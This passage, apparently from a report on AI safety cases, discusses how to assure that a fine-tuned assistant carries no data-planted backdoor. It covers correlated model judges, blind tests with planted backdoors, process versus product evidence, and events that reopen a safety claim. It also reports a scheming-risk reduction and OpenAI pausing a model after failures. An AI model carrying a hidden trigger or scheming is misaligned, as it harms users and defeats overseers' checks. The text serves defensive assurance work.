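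*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes accumulating evidence about the same claim when the sources are independent and averaging it when they are dependent. With averaging, a second favourable opinion doesn't necessarily raise confidence.

*SCAFFOLD* (2026) discusses how one mistake can spread through several assessments. If a single model writes a piece of work, decides what it should achieve, invents the test examples and judges the results, every favourable verdict may repeat the same misunderstanding. The paper gives a familiar formula for the number of independent assessments that *n* correlated ones are worth:

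*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. With *ρ* = 0.5, five model judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is ever worth more than two. The formula isn't directly usable when nobody knows the correlation, which is the usual situation. *SCAFFOLD* also treats a difference in origin as a hypothesis to test, so the fact that the judge and the drafting model come from different companies doesn't prove that their errors are independent.

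The developer can test whether reviewers and auditors miss the same backdoors by giving the reviewers datasets with planted backdoors and the auditors models trained on those datasets. The reviewers missed 14 of the 20 datasets with implied content. Suppose the auditors miss 10 of the 20 models. If the errors are independent, about 7 backdoors should escape both teams. The number could be as low as 4, which would mean the methods complement each other well. It could also be as high as 10, which would mean the review caught nothing that the audit missed. A test with 20 datasets can distinguish 4 from 10 but can't reliably distinguish 7 from 8.

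This is a reason to value a method that fails differently, even if it fails more often. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and found that the ones easiest to use today share almost all their failure modes. Six of the seven could fail if a model generalises dangerously from its alignment training. They argue that a less reliable technique can deserve priority if its failures overlap less with those of the others. They call their analysis exploratory, and it covers training techniques rather than reviews. For the dialogues, their argument favours comparing a model's internal activity before and after training over adding a second model judge.

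### Evidence about the process and the product

Safety engineers have long argued over whether to trust a system because of how people built it or because of how it performs. Process evidence, such as design reviews and approval records, describes the system's development. Product evidence, such as test results, describes the finished system. A data review is product evidence about the dataset but only process evidence about the model.

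Feakins and colleagues don't use these terms in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but much of their criticism is that people writing safety cases for frontier AI neglect the process. When engine makers test what happens if a bird hits a propeller, the test is one step in an argument that covers all of development. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases for AI to start with decisions made before training and continue until the developer retires the system. They object to a separate "pretraining safety case" because each stage of development affects the others. They also think an organisation's culture may matter more as systems become more capable, whereas Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute imply that arguments about culture suit only less capable systems.

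Other engineers distrust process evidence. Many industries use safety integrity levels, which set how dependable a safety function must be and often prescribe development methods to match. Critics doubt that following these methods makes a system as dependable as its level requires. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge "long-standing reservations" about these levels, citing John McDermid's 2001 paper *Software safety: where's the evidence?*, but still think similar standards could help with AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* leans away from prescribed methods and insists on a safe outcome.

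For inductive backdoors, process evidence such as a record of careful data selection supports only a weak prediction about the model, because nobody can yet predict reliably what a model will infer from 38,800 harmless dialogues. Engine makers can use a record of good design decisions to support a prediction about a blade because they know how its material and shape affect its strength.

Product evidence has a different gap, because testers can't deliberately test a trigger they don't know about. Engine makers, by contrast, know that birds are a hazard and can fire one into an engine to test it.

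Using both kinds of evidence is better than using either alone, but the developer also needs to connect them by measuring how a decision about the data affects the model. Feakins and colleagues mention a good example, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This linked a change in training to a measured change in the model, and left a residual risk that a named person could accept or reject. A matched trial makes the same connection for the dialogues, but only for behaviours that the testers manage to bring out.

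### Reopening the claim

The head of safety accepted a claim about particular data, a particular training method and the attacks known at the time. The developer should decide in advance which events would require the claim to be reviewed again.

| Event | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The contractor delivers 5,000 more dialogues | Review them, then repeat the trial on the whole dataset |
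| Changed training method | Engineers replace LoRA with full fine-tuning or choose a new base model | Repeat the trials and the audit |
| New kind of attack | Researchers publish one that the blind test didn't include | Plant examples of it, and search the stored data if the reviewers miss them |
| Custody gap | A log entry is missing or a hash doesn't match | Treat the affected files as unreviewed and find out who had access |
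| Unexplained behaviour | The assistant recommends one bank to customers who mention a wedding | Limit its use, look for the trigger, and compare it with a model trained on other data |

A newly published attack can undermine a claim even if the model hasn't changed. In earlier research, subliminal learning failed between different model families, and training Qwen on data from GPT-4o had almost no effect. A developer could reasonably have argued that text from another company's model was safe in this respect. In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues passed preferences from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1, so any safety case that relied on that argument needed to be reviewed.

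System prompts should also count as new data. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats an updated prompt as a minor change that doesn't by itself call for a new report, though it warns that minor changes can add up. This sensibly limits paperwork, but it is too lenient for a claim about backdoors, because one new sentence in a prompt could contain the trigger. A quick test of the assistant with each new prompt would be a reasonable compromise.

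Sometimes another company makes the change. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build on models that other companies maintain and may update without notice. The developer should keep any outside model it uses at a fixed version, or at least check that the version hasn't changed before relying on an old result.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Its existing tests hadn't covered them. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. Reopening a claim can therefore lead to a temporary pause in access rather than permanent withdrawal of the model.

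Safety cases also need a deadline for the new assessment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a comprehensive update within 14 days if events have significantly invalidated a safety case, or a targeted update within 14 days if they have invalidated only part of it. Two weeks may be too short to retrain and audit a model, but the developer could meet the deadline by withdrawing the affected part of the claim and stating which restrictions apply until the tests are finished.

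One confirmed backdoor may require a developer to revise claims about other models too. If the dialogues are found to have caused one, the developer's record changes from no cases in 40 datasets to one in 41, and the upper limit on the rate rises from about 7% to about 11%. Every safety case that used the old figure then needs the new one, including those for models that weren't trained on the dialogues.
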